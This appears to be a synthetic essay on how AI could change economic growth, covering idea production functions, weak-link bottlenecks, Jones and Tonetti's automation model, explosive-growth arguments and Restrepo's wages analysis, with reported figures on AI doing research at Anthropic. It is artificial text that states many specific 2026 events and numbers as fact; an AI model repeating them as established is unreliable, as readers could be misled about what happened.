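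METR tried to measure results more directly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

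Doubling the pace of progress would be important, but it is far below a factor of 45. Even the largest estimate, 2.9, is below what the equations give for 45 times as much code of the old quality.

### A plateau or a slow start

A plateau and a slow start can both look like a flat line. To identify a plateau, researchers would need to see gains rise and then stop rising among heavy AI users while the models they use continue to improve.

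Among individual workers, the gains are still rising. Developers who took 19 per cent longer with AI in early 2025 took less time with it by the end of the year, and the 2026 pilot found a large difference between two recent models. Demirer and colleagues found that effects on GitHub grew when companies launched major new models, which is inconsistent with a plateau. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. That multiple rose by 54 per cent in the first year and was expected to rise by 25 per cent in the second, so respondents expect the gain to keep growing, but more slowly.

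In Chen and Stratton's data, the amount of work firms finished never rose significantly, so it cannot have levelled off. The data end in March 2026, when many firms had used agents for less than a year. Output could stay close to its current level if humans still have to review code and firms do not assign more people to it. It should start to rise if firms move developers from writing code to reviewing it, or trust AI with more of the reviewing. The use of new applications is similarly flat, and the limit there may be users' time and attention, which better coding tools cannot increase.

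Adoption data come closest to showing a levelling off. Agyekum cites official surveys in which the share of Canadian businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 6.1 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 12.2 per cent a year later and 19.2 per cent in 2026. A logistic curve through those three points levels off at about 29 per cent. It predicts 24 per cent for 2027, very close to the one in four businesses that plan to use AI within twelve months. But three points determine such a curve exactly, so there are no others to test it against. If the last figure had been 21 per cent, the curve would level off at 44 per cent. The annual increase in percentage points was also larger in the second year than in the first. Even if the share of firms stopped rising, each firm could go on using AI for more of its work.

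National productivity growth has sped up, so it shows no plateau. A plateau would also take longer to recognise there than in data on workers or firms. For example, Fernald's paper dating the end of the computer-driven productivity surge to late 2003 came out in 2014.

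## Whether faster research keeps growth from levelling off

AI that speeds up ordinary work adds to output once for each person who adopts it. AI that speeds up research could do more, because discoveries accumulate. Once someone finds a better battery chemistry, every factory can use it from then on. Whether faster research raises growth permanently or only for a few decades depends mostly on how much harder each discovery makes the next one.

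### The equation for new ideas

Economists describe research with an idea production function:

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ

Q is the stock of ideas. Economists usually measure it by TFP, so 1 per cent more ideas means 1 per cent higher TFP. R is research effort, the number of researchers times the effective work each one does, so AI that makes every researcher twice as productive doubles R. The constant q converts effort into ideas. The exponent λ is 1 if twice the effort yields twice as many new ideas, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ is positive if old ideas, including research tools such as the microscope, make new ones easier to find, and negative if people find the easy ideas first.

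Dividing by Q gives the growth rate:

growth of ideas = q × R^λ ÷ Q^(1 − φ)

If φ is 1, Q drops out of the equation and a fixed amount of research sustains steady growth. With λ = 1, doubling research efficiency permanently doubles growth. If φ is below 1, growth slows as Q rises unless R rises too. With λ = 1, doubling R still doubles growth at first, but Q then rises faster, which pulls growth back down. Growth returns to its old rate when Q^(1 − φ) has risen, relative to its old path, by the same factor as R^λ. An m-fold rise in research efficiency therefore raises the long-run stock of ideas by a factor of m^(λ/(1 − φ)) and leaves long-run growth unchanged.

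With λ = 1 and φ = −2, doubling research efficiency multiplies the number of ideas by 2^(1/3), an increase of 26 per cent. The table compares this case with φ = 1, and with efficiency that doubles every ten years. Without AI, ideas would grow by 1.5 per cent a year in each case. The table shows the number of ideas as a multiple of that path, with the growth rate in brackets.

| Years | One doubling, φ = −2 | One doubling, φ = 1 | A doubling every ten years, φ = −2 |
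|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (3.0%) | 1.00 (3.0%) | 1.00 (1.5%) |
| 10 | 1.11 (2.2%) | 1.16 (3.0%) | 1.05 (2.6%) |
| 25 | 1.19 (1.8%) | 1.45 (3.0%) | 1.34 (3.5%) |
| 50 | 1.24 (1.6%) | 2.12 (3.0%) | 2.33 (3.8%) |
| 100 | 1.26 (1.5%) | 4.48 (3.0%) | 7.39 (3.8%) |

Half of the 26 per cent gain arrives in about 13 years, and the rest takes several decades. Output eventually gains more than that because firms add capital, as in the Solow model. With a capital share of 0.4, output ends up 47 per cent above its old path.

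### Ideas get harder to find

The data clearly favour a φ below 1. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured American research effort as spending on research, software and other intellectual property, divided by the earnings of highly educated workers. Effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. If φ and λ were both 1, TFP growth should also have risen 23-fold, but it fell by a little under half. Growth per unit of research effort, which they call research productivity, therefore fell 41-fold. It halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

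Defenders of φ = 1 reply that the number of products may grow along with the number of researchers, so that each product gets the same research as before and improves at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this by looking at individual products and firms. Doubling the density of computer chips takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial fell from more than eight to just over one. In their sample of listed companies, research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of firms. The few exceptions to the decline include one of two measures for cotton yields, and cancer research between 1975 and the mid-1980s.

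Constant exponential growth is a suitable benchmark here because level effects and growth effects differ in what they do to percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short blog post, questions why it should be the benchmark. That is a fair question when judging whether science is in decline, since a researcher who adds the same absolute amount each year would score worse and worse by this measure.

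The data are less informative about the exact value of φ. If λ is 1, the economy-wide estimate implies a φ of about −2.4, and doubling research efficiency would give 23 per cent more ideas. If λ is 0.5, the same data imply a φ of −0.7, but the gain is still 23 per cent, because the data determine the ratio λ/(1 − φ) but not the two exponents separately. A bigger worry is how to measure research effort. If effort grew half as fast as Bloom and colleagues think, the gain would be about 40 per cent.

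Estimates of 1 − φ also vary widely by field. The estimate for chips is only 0.2, so doubling research efficiency would eventually make chips 32 times as dense as on the old path. That puts the industry ten years ahead of schedule, similar to the lead of about 13 years that the same doubling gives the whole economy. In both cases the lead equals the time it takes research productivity to halve.

*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, focuses more on what happens after a discovery. The number of researchers has already grown enormously, and ideas still face barriers to implementation. If these barriers explain part of the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured, AI that only produced more ideas would add less to growth than the equation implies.

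### One improvement or a series of them

The third column of the table shows a growth effect even though φ is −2. When φ is below 1,

long-run growth of ideas = λ × growth of R ÷ (1 − φ)

A single jump in efficiency does not change the long-run growth rate of R. If efficiency keeps rising, R grows faster for as long as the rise lasts. At φ = −2, each extra percentage point of efficiency growth adds a third of a percentage point to the growth of ideas.

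Research efficiency may have to keep rising just to prevent a slowdown. At φ = −2, growth of 1.5 per cent requires research effort to grow by 4.5 per cent a year, and the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population for ever. If the number of researchers grew by 1 per cent a year, growth would eventually fall to about 0.3 per cent. AI would then have to double research efficiency about every 20 years to keep growth at 1.5 per cent.

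Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, points out that a sustained rise in TFP growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year would make living standards 50 times as high after 150 years. (He is not the Charles Jones who wrote about weak links and co-authored the study with Bloom.) By the formula above, with φ = −2, research efficiency would have to rise about 35-fold over that period, on top of the usual growth in research effort.

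AI could also raise long-run growth by raising φ. Benjamin Jones has argued that discoveries become harder partly because each person can master only a shrinking share of human knowledge. An AI system that draws on many fields at once might reduce this difficulty. If φ rose from −2 to −1 and research effort kept growing by 4.5 per cent a year, long-run growth would rise from 1.5 to 2.25 per cent. So far this is only a possibility, because the estimates of φ come from decades when people did nearly all the thinking.

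### Bottlenecks inside research

Research is also made up of tasks. A drug project, for example, involves choosing a target, designing a compound, testing it in cells, animals and people, and checking the results. In Benjamin Jones's model, AI can take on more of these tasks or get better at the ones it already does, and his central case corresponds to a σ of 0.5 between tasks. Research teams can move their budget towards the slower tasks, so the same formula applies as in an economy where workers can change jobs.

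The table gives his results for AI that becomes infinitely productive at its tasks, when machines of all kinds initially account for a third of research spending. In the last column, the speed-up enters the idea production function as a single improvement, with φ = −2.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Rate of progress at first | Ideas in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do | 1.44 times | 1.13 times |
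| Everything machines do | 2.25 times | 1.31 times |
| The same, plus a quarter of human research tasks | 4 times | 1.59 times |
| The same, plus half of human research tasks | 9 times | 2.08 times |
| The same, plus nine tenths of human research tasks | 225 times | 6.1 times |

The table includes the first row because much research equipment, such as particle accelerators and telescopes, does work that AI cannot take over. Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. To meet that standard, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks, however good it was at the ones it already did.

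His value for σ comes from an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found bottlenecks in every one of hundreds of scientific and technological fields and a σ of about 0.5 in the median field. That study compared differences between people, though, not between machines. Like Charles Jones, he points out that computers have made some research tasks vastly faster without speeding up research as a whole by nearly as much. Better tools can also create new work for people. In particle physics, computers took over enormous calculations, but people still do a large share of the important research tasks.

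Checking is a bottleneck in projects that fit the O-ring model, such as designing a rocket or a building. Jones therefore thinks AI that can verify its own work could matter a great deal, since people would have less to check. He expects the largest effects in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and smaller ones in drug development, where much of the work is running experiments.

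The weak links of the wider economy would then limit how much fast progress in a few fields raises output, a problem Jones calls a double bottleneck. For example, chips that are 32 times as dense do not make the economy 32 times as productive.

Because of these ceilings, AI that keeps improving forever at a fixed set of research tasks gives only a one-time gain in research efficiency in the long run. For efficiency to keep rising, AI has to keep taking over more of the tasks that people do. If σ is 0.5 and AI does its tasks at almost no cost, the share of tasks left to people would have to halve every 20 years for research efficiency to double every ten.

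### Which ideas AI helps to find

Many discoveries combine existing ideas, and there are too many possible combinations for people to try them all. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) describe AI as a tool for searching these combinations. They expect uneven gains. AI is already a strong aid to design, as with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but it helps in subtler ways with generating questions.

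*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) adds competition between firms. In its model, each firm chooses the distance between the ideas it combines. Distant ideas are harder to combine but add more to knowledge. A firm that succeeds earns monopoly profits until a rival makes the next discovery. AI helps most with distant ideas. With the paper's baseline numbers, AI that does 80 per cent of research tasks makes success 1.85 times as frequent for ideas one unit apart and 3.4 times as frequent for ideas two units apart.

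But distant discoveries also open new fields to rivals. In the same baseline, a discovery two units away attracts 2.7 times as many competing firms as a discovery one unit away, and a rival replaces it 2.7 times as quickly. When AI does more than about 80 per cent of research tasks, firms retreat to closer, safer combinations. Knowledge still grows faster, because discoveries come more often. In a second set of numbers, where distant discoveries are worth more but rivals respond more strongly, firms start to retreat at 25 per cent automation, and knowledge grows fastest at about 70 per cent automation.

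This model cannot show whether better research raises growth permanently, because it assumes that each discovery raises knowledge by a percentage that does not shrink as knowledge accumulates. A constant number of research firms therefore produces constant growth. This is the φ = 1 case, which the evidence on research productivity contradicts. The model is more useful as a warning that AI could lead to more discoveries but make each one smaller.

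Theory and evidence are both divided on that point. Bazzichi and colleagues cite work by Joshua Gans that reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, in which limited AI favours incremental research and only very capable AI favours novel work. They also cite a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 per cent. After the release of AlphaFold2, however, basic research increased most on proteins whose structure had been unknown.

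### How much research AI does now

Research with AI has gone furthest in mathematics. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Both proofs came in a form that a computer can check, neither needed a laboratory, and people had chosen the questions long before, in 1859 for the Riemann hypothesis. These results therefore show what AI can do without three of the usual bottlenecks, and are weaker evidence about fields that need experiments.

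AI research is the other leading case, and there AI has begun to do more than calculation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal Anthropic experiment on whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026.

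In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the share had been 1 per cent in March. Claude worked with people on more than 90 per cent of the research and did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's main internal platform. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it wants outside evaluators to verify such figures, which for now rest on ratings by its own models.

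If AI did 26 per cent of research at no cost and people did the rest at their old speed, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast at σ = 0.5. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, which lowers the figure, but Claude also helps with most of the rest, which raises it. METR's estimate of a doubling on well-defined tasks is close to 1.8. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

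Outsiders disagree with Anthropic about how far AI research has been automated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In its separate assessment, METR says that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that the existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that most of it comes from what companies choose to publish.

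The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in five months could be the start of a long rise or the steep part of an S-curve. Either way, most of the acceleration would come after AI is already doing most of the research. With σ at 0.5 and AI doing its part at no cost, progress is 4 times as fast when AI does half of the research, 16 times as fast at three quarters, and 100 times as fast at nine tenths.

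## What changes when AI can do the remaining human tasks

Output levels off in a weak-link economy because people keep doing some essential tasks at close to their old speed. The fewer of those tasks are left, the higher output rises before it levels off. The table shows the ceiling on output when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3 and AI can do unlimited amounts of every other task.

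| Share of spending on tasks that stay human | Output multiplier if no workers move to those tasks | Output multiplier if everyone moves to them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 27 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 72 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 720 |

Output would level off only at 72 times today's level, which an economy growing at 5 per cent a year would take 88 years to reach. If AI could do the remaining human tasks too, there would be no ceiling. Any forecast of levelling off therefore depends on the few tasks that are hardest to automate.

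### Three long-run cases

Jones and Tonetti rank tasks by how large an advantage machines have over people, and firms automate them in that order, starting where the advantage is largest. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, so firms keep automating more tasks. The long-run outcome depends on how good machines can become at the last tasks.

Machines may never be able to do some of the remaining human tasks, whatever researchers discover. In Jones and Tonetti's example, machines can never do 5 per cent of tasks, which gives the 3.6-fold gain in the table. Growth then falls to 0.5 per cent a year, their assumed rate of human improvement. Living standards would double every 139 years instead of every 35. Capital's share of income would fall to zero, because machine work would be so plentiful that it cost almost nothing.

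At the other extreme, machines become cheaper than people at every task by some date. Output is then simply proportional to capital:

Y = B × K

Here B is what one unit of capital produces in a year. In Solow's model, extra capital adds less and less output because there are too few workers to use it. Machines that run themselves and build other machines don't need workers, so doubling capital doubles output.

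This alone does not make growth explode. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the economy invests 20 per cent of its output, loses 5 per cent of its capital to wear each year and starts with 2.5 units of capital per unit of output. If machines took over every task at that point, output would grow by 0.20 ÷ 2.5 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. But doubling B would raise growth to 11 per cent, and doubling it again would raise it to 27 per cent. Faster growth also funds more research, which raises B sooner.

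In the middle case, machines can do any task except the last one. The share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it. Capital's share of income settles at about 36 per cent because two forces balance. Machines keep taking over more tasks, which raises capital's share, and they keep making those tasks cheaper, which lowers it.

### Φ, a measure of feedback

Growth in the middle case can settle down or explode, and Jones and Tonetti derive one number, Φ, that decides which. It measures how much of a rise in output comes back as a further rise, once research and automation have responded:

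Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × [θ_L + s/(1 − s) × θ_K]

λ and φ are the exponents of the idea production function, and s is the share of income at which capital settles. θ_K and θ_L are the percentages by which machines and people improve at their tasks when the stock of ideas grows by 1 per cent.

For American private business, Jones and Tonetti set θ_K at 4.13 and θ_L at 0.5. If output rises by 1 per cent, it funds 1 per cent more research, which eventually yields a third of a per cent more ideas, since λ is 1 and φ is −2. Each 1 per cent increase in ideas raises output per person by 0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13, or 2.86 per cent, including the effect of extra machines bought with the extra output. A third of 2.86 is 0.95, so the initial 1 per cent rise in output eventually leads to a further rise of 0.95 per cent.

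That 0.95 per cent funds more research, which raises output by another 0.90 per cent, then 0.86, and so on. The rounds shrink, so they add up to a finite total of 19 per cent. Population growth of 1 per cent a year starts a new chain every year, so growth of output per person approaches 19 per cent a year. With a Φ of 0.9 it would approach 9 per cent. At a Φ of 1 the rounds stay the same size, and above 1 each is larger than the last, so growth explodes even if the population never grows. With figures from the computer industry, where machines improve much faster, θ_K is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

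The private-business figure is so close to 1 that small changes would push it above 1. Capital received 42 per cent of income in 2023. If it kept that share instead of settling at 36 per cent, Φ would be 1.16.

Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that needs fewer parameters:

Φ ≈ [people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)] ÷ growth of output

The automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. People improve by 0.5 per cent a year and total output grows by 3 per cent, so Φ passes 1 when the automation rate passes 1.75 per cent. Jones and Tonetti estimate a historical rate of 1.7 per cent, based on ChatGPT's ratings. If the true rate were half that, Φ would be 0.57 and long-run growth only 1.3 per cent a year. Growth could therefore eventually explode or be slower than today's, depending on how accurate those ratings are.

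### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti ran the full model from 2020, once with each set of figures. Both runs include automation of research and production. The table gives output per person in the middle case, and the trend is growth of 2 per cent a year.

| | Private business | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Machines' yearly improvement beyond people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
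| Growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Level against trend | 3% higher in 2040, 13% in 2060, 35% in 2080 | 1.4 times in 2030, 2.4 times in 2040, 7.4 times in 2050 |

In the simulation, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people have to do some tasks forever. No economy can have infinite income, so the equations stop describing anything possible at that date. The date is surprisingly late. A simple equation with the same Φ and the same starting growth would reach infinity in about 22 years. Weak links nearly double that time, because machines first have to take over almost every task.

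The results have changed between versions. In January, Jones and Tonetti had the slow run 19 per cent above trend in 2060, and in March they had it 13 per cent above. In his May slides, Jones put it at 15 per cent and raised 2040 growth in the fast run from 9.6 to 13 per cent.

The fast run starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year in 2020, but American output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019. The acceleration has not happened on the run's schedule, though a similar one could still start later.

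In the slow simulation, current data cannot show which long-run case the economy is in. Jones and Tonetti simulated 3 per cent of tasks staying human for ever, none staying human, and the middle case, and the three paths are practically the same for the next 75 years. People still did about 19 per cent of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7 per cent of the remainder each year, the human share would take about 109 years to fall to 3 per cent, and only then would it matter whether machines could do the rest. Automation speeds up in the simulation, which shortens the wait, but GDP figures from the 2020s still provide almost no evidence about tasks that nobody will try to automate until much later. A rise in the automation rate would be a far earlier sign.

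### The case for explosive growth

Jones and Tonetti's model allows for an explosion, so their disagreement with economists who expect one is largely about timing. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as growth about ten times as fast as today's. They argue that AI could revive the increasing returns that made growth accelerate over much of human history. In the past, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when families stopped having more children as they got richer. AI workers could restore it, because firms can buy as many as they can afford.

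Suppose AI can do everything people do, and an economy doubles its machines, AI workers and AI researchers. The extra machines and workers alone double output. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, doubling the research also yields 26 per cent more ideas, so output rises to about 2.5 times its original level. Investing the same share of this larger output makes the next expansion faster. The process continues even if ideas get much harder to find, because output still slightly more than doubles when φ is very negative.

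Inputs in fixed supply are a more serious obstacle. If land, minerals and sites for power stations earned more than a third of all income, doubling everything else would no longer double output, even with the extra ideas. That threshold assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between these inputs and the rest. With a lower σ, their share of income would rise as everything else became abundant, and the growth explosion would eventually end. Trammell and Korinek also find that natural resources affect whether wages rise or fall. They are more definite about growth, concluding that automating all production would raise it dramatically even if people still did the research, while automating research alone might not.

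Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) turns this argument into a simulator that users can run with their own assumptions. The first part converts spending on chips, data centres and research into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. The second converts effective compute into automation, both by widening the range of tasks AI can do and by supplying more digital workers for the tasks it can already do. The last part calculates the economy's output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

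Jones and Tonetti estimate the speed of automation from seven decades of history, whereas in GATE, Epoch AI's model, more investment can speed it up. If automating the next set of tasks promises large profits, the economy spends more on computing and automates them sooner. Epoch AI also includes constraints that slow this process, such as tasks that improve slowly, the cost of expanding data centres quickly, limits on energy, and the heat that computing gives off.

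GATE leans towards fast growth because it assumes a single planner chooses all investment for the good of consumers, although an optional setting makes the planner undervalue research. Leaving out technical progress unrelated to AI pushes it towards slower growth. Epoch AI also lists as simplifications that the set of tasks never changes and that training data never run short. The weakest point is that users have to enter a figure for the computing power needed for full automation, which nobody knows.

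Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, drop the assumption that all ideas are alike. In their model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, so fields that would each slow down alone can accelerate together. Suppose every 1 per cent improvement in software leads to a further 0.8 per cent in software and 0.3 per cent in chips, while every 1 per cent improvement in chips leads to 0.8 per cent in software and 0.1 per cent in chips. On its own, each field's improvements would shrink every round. But if software improves by 1 per cent and chips by 0.3 per cent, the next round brings improvements of 1.04 and 0.33 per cent, and they keep growing.

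An average over the whole economy hides links like these, as well as how much more some fields, such as chips, gain from extra research than others. Davidson and colleagues add a second feedback loop, in which higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere produces infinite growth within six years.

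They accept that bottlenecks exist but find that these do not prevent the explosion if task automation advances fast enough. The starting assumption, full automation of software research, is still far off, since Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026. The six years should therefore count from whenever that happens.

### Objections to the weak-link forecast

Coey accepts Jones and Tonetti's account of the past but thinks their model leaves out what is new about AI. In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task in fixed proportions, whereas Coey expects companies to aim their research at whatever holds them back, because that is most profitable. But companies have always had this incentive, and the historical automation rate of 1.7 per cent a year is what they achieved with it. For the rate to jump, AI would have to make the hard tasks easier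 to automate, not just more profitable to automate.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input, whose number grows with investment. Jones and Tonetti's model already covers digital workers as a kind of capital, because it lets machines fully replace people in any task machines can do. Adding them separately would change the result only if they could take over the last human tasks sooner. Qian and Liu's fourth and fifth models, which add AI's output to people's, avoid the ceiling because they assume AI can already do those tasks.

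The exponents of the idea production function may not stay fixed either. Coey argues that AI could raise φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, and λ by directing their effort better. If φ rose from −2 to −1 and nothing else changed, Φ for private business would rise from 0.95 to 1.43. That is enough for an explosion, but starting from 2 per cent growth, the simple equation takes about 116 years to reach infinity. Better research tools change the forecast for this century much less than faster automation does.

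Jones and Tonetti assign each task either to people or to machines, but Coey also suggests that people and AI could do the hardest tasks together. If AI kept improving, people might then get better at those tasks by 2 per cent a year instead of 0.5, and growth would never fall below 2 per cent, even if some tasks always needed people. If some work always needs people, the long-run growth rate therefore depends on whether AI's help with that work keeps improving or reaches a limit, as it does in the simplest collaborator models. Nobody has measured this for tasks such as nursing or electrical repairs.

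Coey's remaining objection is that a single stock of ideas cannot represent AI that improves itself. The model by Davidson and colleagues is one answer.

### Wages when computers can do all essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens to workers once AI can do every task that still needs a human. He assumes that researchers develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a way to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or perhaps academic economics, can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows.

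Restrepo proves that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. One might expect people and AI to specialise instead, as trading countries do. But if people alone did one essential task, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else multiplied, and moving some computing power to that task would raise output. When all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

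Y = A × (Q + H)

Once AI can do the remaining human tasks, output is A × (Q + H), where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. The contributions of people and computers now add together instead of multiplying each other. In the long run, output grows at the same rate as Q, and labour's share of income, H ÷ (Q + H), shrinks towards zero.

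Each person's wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do their most demanding task. If an hour of a translator's hardest work took $30 of computing, no client would pay her more than $30 an hour. Supplementary work pays even less than its computing cost, since otherwise firms would automate it. Wages therefore stop rising with GDP but do not fall to zero.

Restrepo's figures suggest that this would take time even after AGI arrived. He uses an early 2023 estimate of about 10^21 operations a second for the world's computing capacity, and puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would have 80,000 to 8 million times the computers' capacity. If computing capacity grew 2.8-fold a year, as China's AI computing did in the year to June 2026, it would catch up in 11 to 16 years. At 50 per cent growth a year, it would take 28 to 39. If capacity doubled every two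 years after catching up, labour's share would fall from a half to a fifth in four years and to 3 per cent in ten. The comparison is crude, because AI may need far more or far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

Restrepo also finds that total wages end up higher than before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could leave, set up an economy without AI and earn what they used to. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the group would have to compete with the AI economy for land or energy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that the comparison is with an economy that has no computers at all, so it does not show whether workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. Wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. Thompson et al. also doubt that wages would keep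 matching workers' contributions if owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics.

Individual workers could lose even if the total rose. If computing power is scarce when AI learns to do a job, automation spreads gradually and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and only the software is missing, firms automate a task as soon as the software works. People whose last remaining task is automated this way suddenly lose the premium their scarce skill had earned.

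Growth in Restrepo's economy never explodes, even when AI does the science. With φ at −2, automating research makes output grow a third faster than computing power, so computing growth of 10 per cent a year gives output growth of 13.3 per cent. The result follows from his assumption that computing power grows at a set rate, whatever happens to the economy. In Davidson and colleagues' model, higher output funds faster progress, and that loop makes growth explode. Thompson and colleagues urge economists to model how the economy produces computing power, because the path to the end point may matter more than the end point itself.

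### Speed, robots, energy and the human touch

Much of the dispute is about how fast AI will take over the remaining tasks. To leave people with 1 per cent of tasks ten years from now, instead of 19, firms would have to automate about a quarter of the remaining tasks every year, some fifteen times the historical rate. Thompson and colleagues expect slow progress because AI that can do a task may cost more than the person doing it. They cite Svanberg and colleagues, who found that some human work stays cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. But at that pace most of the tasks become profitable to automate within about ten years, and costs are now falling faster. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The price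 of computing is therefore becoming a weaker reason to expect delay, and the time firms take to reorganise is a stronger one.

Thompson and colleagues also pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules. When they wrote, the best AI scored 16 per cent and the average person 62 per cent. They thought AI might need many orders of magnitude more computing power to surpass people on such tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

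Physical work is harder to judge. The blogger who expects general-purpose robots around 2030 also expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, more than double the fastest of Jones's forecasts. The blogger argues that AI can now learn almost any skill, so robots mainly need more data, more computing power and ordinary engineering, and that manual work will see the same steep progress as METR's time horizons. But those horizons measure only software tasks, and driving suggests that automating physical work can be slow. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 driverless-vehicle race held by DARPA, the American defence research agency. If robots did match people at most manual work by 2030, Jones and Tonetti's slow run would be wrong by decades, whatever the value of σ.

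Even the blogger expects weak links to remain after that, mostly in energy rather than human labour. Computing power has limits too. Thompson and colleagues report that the yearly improvement in microprocessors fell from 52 per cent between 1994 and 2003 to 4 per cent between 2015 and 2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better software has made up for much of this so far. Between 2014 and 2023, it improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, or roughly a tripling every year, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. If software and hardware both stopped improving, more computing would cost proportionally more, and growth would be limited by how fast the economy could build data centres and power stations.

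Finally, people may prefer to get some services from other people. Restrepo doubts this would hold for much essential work. Few parents would refuse a much better diagnosis for a sick child because it came from a machine. Thompson and colleagues give sport as a clearer case, since spectators care about human effort, but they point out that output can keep growing without the remaining human tasks if enough others are automated.

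Whether a taste for human service slows growth again depends on σ, here between human services and everything else. Suppose human services account for 10 per cent of spending and their quantity never changes, while machines produce 81 times as much of everything else. With σ at 2, the share of spending on human services falls to about 1 per cent, and output keeps rising as machines make more. With σ at 0.5, that share rises to 90 per cent, and total output can never exceed ten times its starting level. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that richer people shift their spending towards healthcare, education and entertainment, which makes the second outcome more plausible, provided people still want humans to provide these services.
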